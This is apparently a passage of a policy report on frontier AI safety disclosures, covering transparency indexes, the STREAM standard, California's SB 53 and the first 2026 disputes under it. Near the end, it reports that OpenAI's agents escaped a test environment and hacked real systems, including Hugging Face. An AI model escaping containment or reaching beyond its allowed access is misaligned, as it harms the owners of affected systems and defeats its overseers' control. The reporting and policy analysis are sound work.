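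The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers rewrote many of the items between the two editions. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from an excellent one. If so, the index may encourage companies to publish something, but it gives Google little reason to make an adequate report thorough.

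In December, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI and Google the same C for information sharing but graded xAI lower on risk assessment. The information-sharing grade is therefore a poor guide to a company's test reporting.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes fit what the two companies had published by then, but the ranks alone are weak evidence. In December, xAI's overall score was 1.17 and Meta's was 1.10, so a tiny change could have reversed their order. The fall in xAI's overall grade from a D to a fail is stronger evidence. The index came out just before SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, so that launch did not affect the grade.

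No company did well, with Anthropic getting a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each getting a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers thought all three, and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company can therefore publish better reports while weakening its commitments to act on the findings.

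### A stricter test of the better reports

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is much better at distinguishing an informative result from a mere mention. Its criteria cover, for example, how many questions a test had, which version of the model was tested, and how human experts performed. A report gets partial credit for giving a stated minimum of detail and full credit for giving most of the detail listed in the standard.

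Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, scoring each test separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 fully or partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria on any test. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 on any test.

That Google document was the long technical report from June, not the thin card from April. Google had compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. Still, readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not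 that it was now about as good as an expert.

Google did better on one point, as the only one of the three companies to give labelled margins of error for its virology result. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others.

The first version of STREAM covers only written chemical and biological tests. It leaves out studies with people and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers. Google later relied heavily on that kind of expert judgement in its weapons verdicts. Reed and colleagues also left out companies that had published no report, or too little for a useful comparison.

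### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). The law applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. In the text of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the basic report consists of the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

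1. its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
4. other steps it took to follow the framework.

A model card can serve as the report. A company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

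Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries partly address Stein-Perlman's worry about models that companies use for months before release, but they stay confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

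### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised that version in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 releases.

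Illinois's governor signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Auditors could see the test results behind a company's safety conclusions, which a sparse model card leaves out.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models. They publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore have a detailed report on a model whose public card contains little safety detail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

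Signing may have little effect on what the public learns. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the Stanford index, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

### How the 2025 cases entered the debate

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an obvious example for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, to cite, but a journalist drew the clearest link between the model and the bill. Wiener turned the bill into a transparency measure on 9 July 2025, the day xAI released Grok 4, so his announcement came too early to mention the missing Grok 4 card. In that announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he drew on the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier safety bill.

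Senator Scott Wiener's office cited voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when arguing for SB 53, which it presented as a way to turn those promises into law and create "a level playing field". This argument was friendlier than the one in the British parliamentarians' letter, and it also addressed the race to the bottom that Bankston feared.

The TechCrunch story *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* said that Google had published no safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro until months after the model's release, and that the proposed California bill could force companies to disclose more. Only the full technical report took that long. Google published the first model card and the dangerous-capability results within weeks of the release.

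xAI became an example when Newsom signed the bill. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, advised the company to take heed of the new law, because its Grok Code Fast 1 model had exceeded the limit on dishonesty in xAI's own framework. That was a better illustration of SB 53 than a late card, since the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### Would the 2025 documents pass today?

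The table shows how the law would apply to Google's card of 16 April 2025 and to a launch without a card, such as Grok 3's or Grok 4's. This assumes that Google and xAI count as large developers and that their models used enough computing power to be covered.

| Requirement | Google's April card | No card at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish before or at deployment | Fails, by 22 days | Fails |
| Give the basic facts about the model | Google could have added anything missing in a few lines | Fails |
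| Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk | Doubtful: one bullet point naming the framework | Fails |
| Summarise the results | Fails | Fails |
| State how far outside evaluators took part | Fails: it mentions only people outside the development team | Fails |
| Summarise other steps taken under the framework | Partly: it names the internal council that approved the release | Fails |

Google could not easily have avoided the deadline by calling the release "experimental". The law exempts sharing a model with outsiders when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exemption would cover a small group of testers but would be hard to apply to a product open to all Gemini users. California's definition of deployment is close to the one the parliamentarians had asked Google to adopt.

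Google would have had a better argument about the missing results. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a company conducts under its framework. In 2025, Google's framework allowed it to test at intervals, so if it had not yet tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, it could have argued that it had nothing to summarise. It would still have had to explain how it had followed the framework, perhaps by describing its tests of Gemini 2.0 and its forecast for the next model, and even that would have given readers more information than the bullet point did.

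The law probably would not have covered Llama 4. Meta reported that Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 40 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb for training compute is to multiply the product of those numbers by six, which gives about 4 × 10^24 operations, or roughly a twenty-fifth of California's threshold. Maverick trained on fewer tokens and used less compute. This exclusion is a large gap in the law, because anyone can download Llama 4 and the copies cannot be recalled. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

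A covered company has to write very little. Suppose the invented developer Alder takes its original two-sentence card and adds the basic facts, a sentence saying that no outsiders took part, and another listing its safeguards. If Alder publishes the card on release day, it has arguably complied. The law requires a summary of the results, but not a score, a human baseline or a cut-off.

### The first disputes

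The Midas Project has accused OpenAI and SpaceXAI of breaking the law with releases in 2026. None of the accusations is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model OpenAI classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project claimed this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

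OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones. It also called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

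OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had clarified the rule before it had a model that might break it. But outsiders could argue about this only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the rating.

According to the Center for AI Safety, the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by launching Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. SpaceXAI's model card is dated six days after the launch. The law allows no grace period, so the company missed the deadline unless it had published the required information elsewhere. Grok 4.5 had not yet reached SpaceXAI's consumer apps, but the card lists the company's API, its coding tools and several outside platforms as ways to get the model, and giving customers access through any of these counts as deployment.

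The deadline is the clearest duty in the law, so enforcing it matters even for a six-day delay, which may seem too small to punish after the 42 days for Grok 4. If the attorney general ignores a breach that anyone can confirm by comparing two dates, companies have little reason to expect action on harder questions, such as whether a summary is misleading.

The third complaint came in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control.

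California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents escaped a test environment that summer and hacked real systems. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the suit concerns the attacks and OpenAI's alleged obstruction of the investigation, not a missing model card. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, which Wiener considered a mistake.

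The suit bears on how much companies disclose when they have a choice. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of messages. If this is true, even an investigator with legal powers had trouble getting the details.

### Whether a legal minimum produces depth

Critics argued from the start that SB 53 required too little. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under it a company only had to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and stick to it, changing it when necessary.

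SpaceXAI's cards suggest he is right that the law sets a low minimum. In the Grok 4.5 card, the company calls the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold". That is a summary of a result, so it may well satisfy the law even without a published threshold.

The law may encourage vagueness. Before 2026, a company that broke a precise promise got some bad publicity. Now it may also face a penalty, so precise promises are riskier than loose ones. xAI declared its framework compliant with SB 53 in December 2025, then dropped the two numerical release conditions in June 2026. Nothing shows that the law caused this change. But OpenAI also relied on loose wording to defend GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests the incentive is real.

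Even a thin statement is worth more when a company can be punished for making it falsely. Readers used to have to take Alder's sentence "The model did not reach our critical threshold" on trust. Under SB 53, the attorney general can investigate whether it is true, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. The duty to publish on time also matters by itself, because Google would now have to summarise a result like Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert at launch.

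This reply works only if someone enforces the law, and it leaves out how other researchers can use detailed results. The attorney general can establish that Alder's model scored below its threshold, but outside experts need the score, the method and the baseline to judge whether that threshold was scientifically sensible. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed letting government agencies set reporting and safety standards, which could include minimum safety measures. STREAM would be a natural starting point for chemical and biological tests, though regulators would need to make allowances for hazardous details.

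In August 2026, after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

SpaceXAI is opposing public disclosure requirements in a lawsuit against California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Chris MacKenzie, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, who thinks the company will probably lose. He worries that a SpaceXAI win would threaten the laws in all three states and stop Congress from requiring this kind of disclosure.
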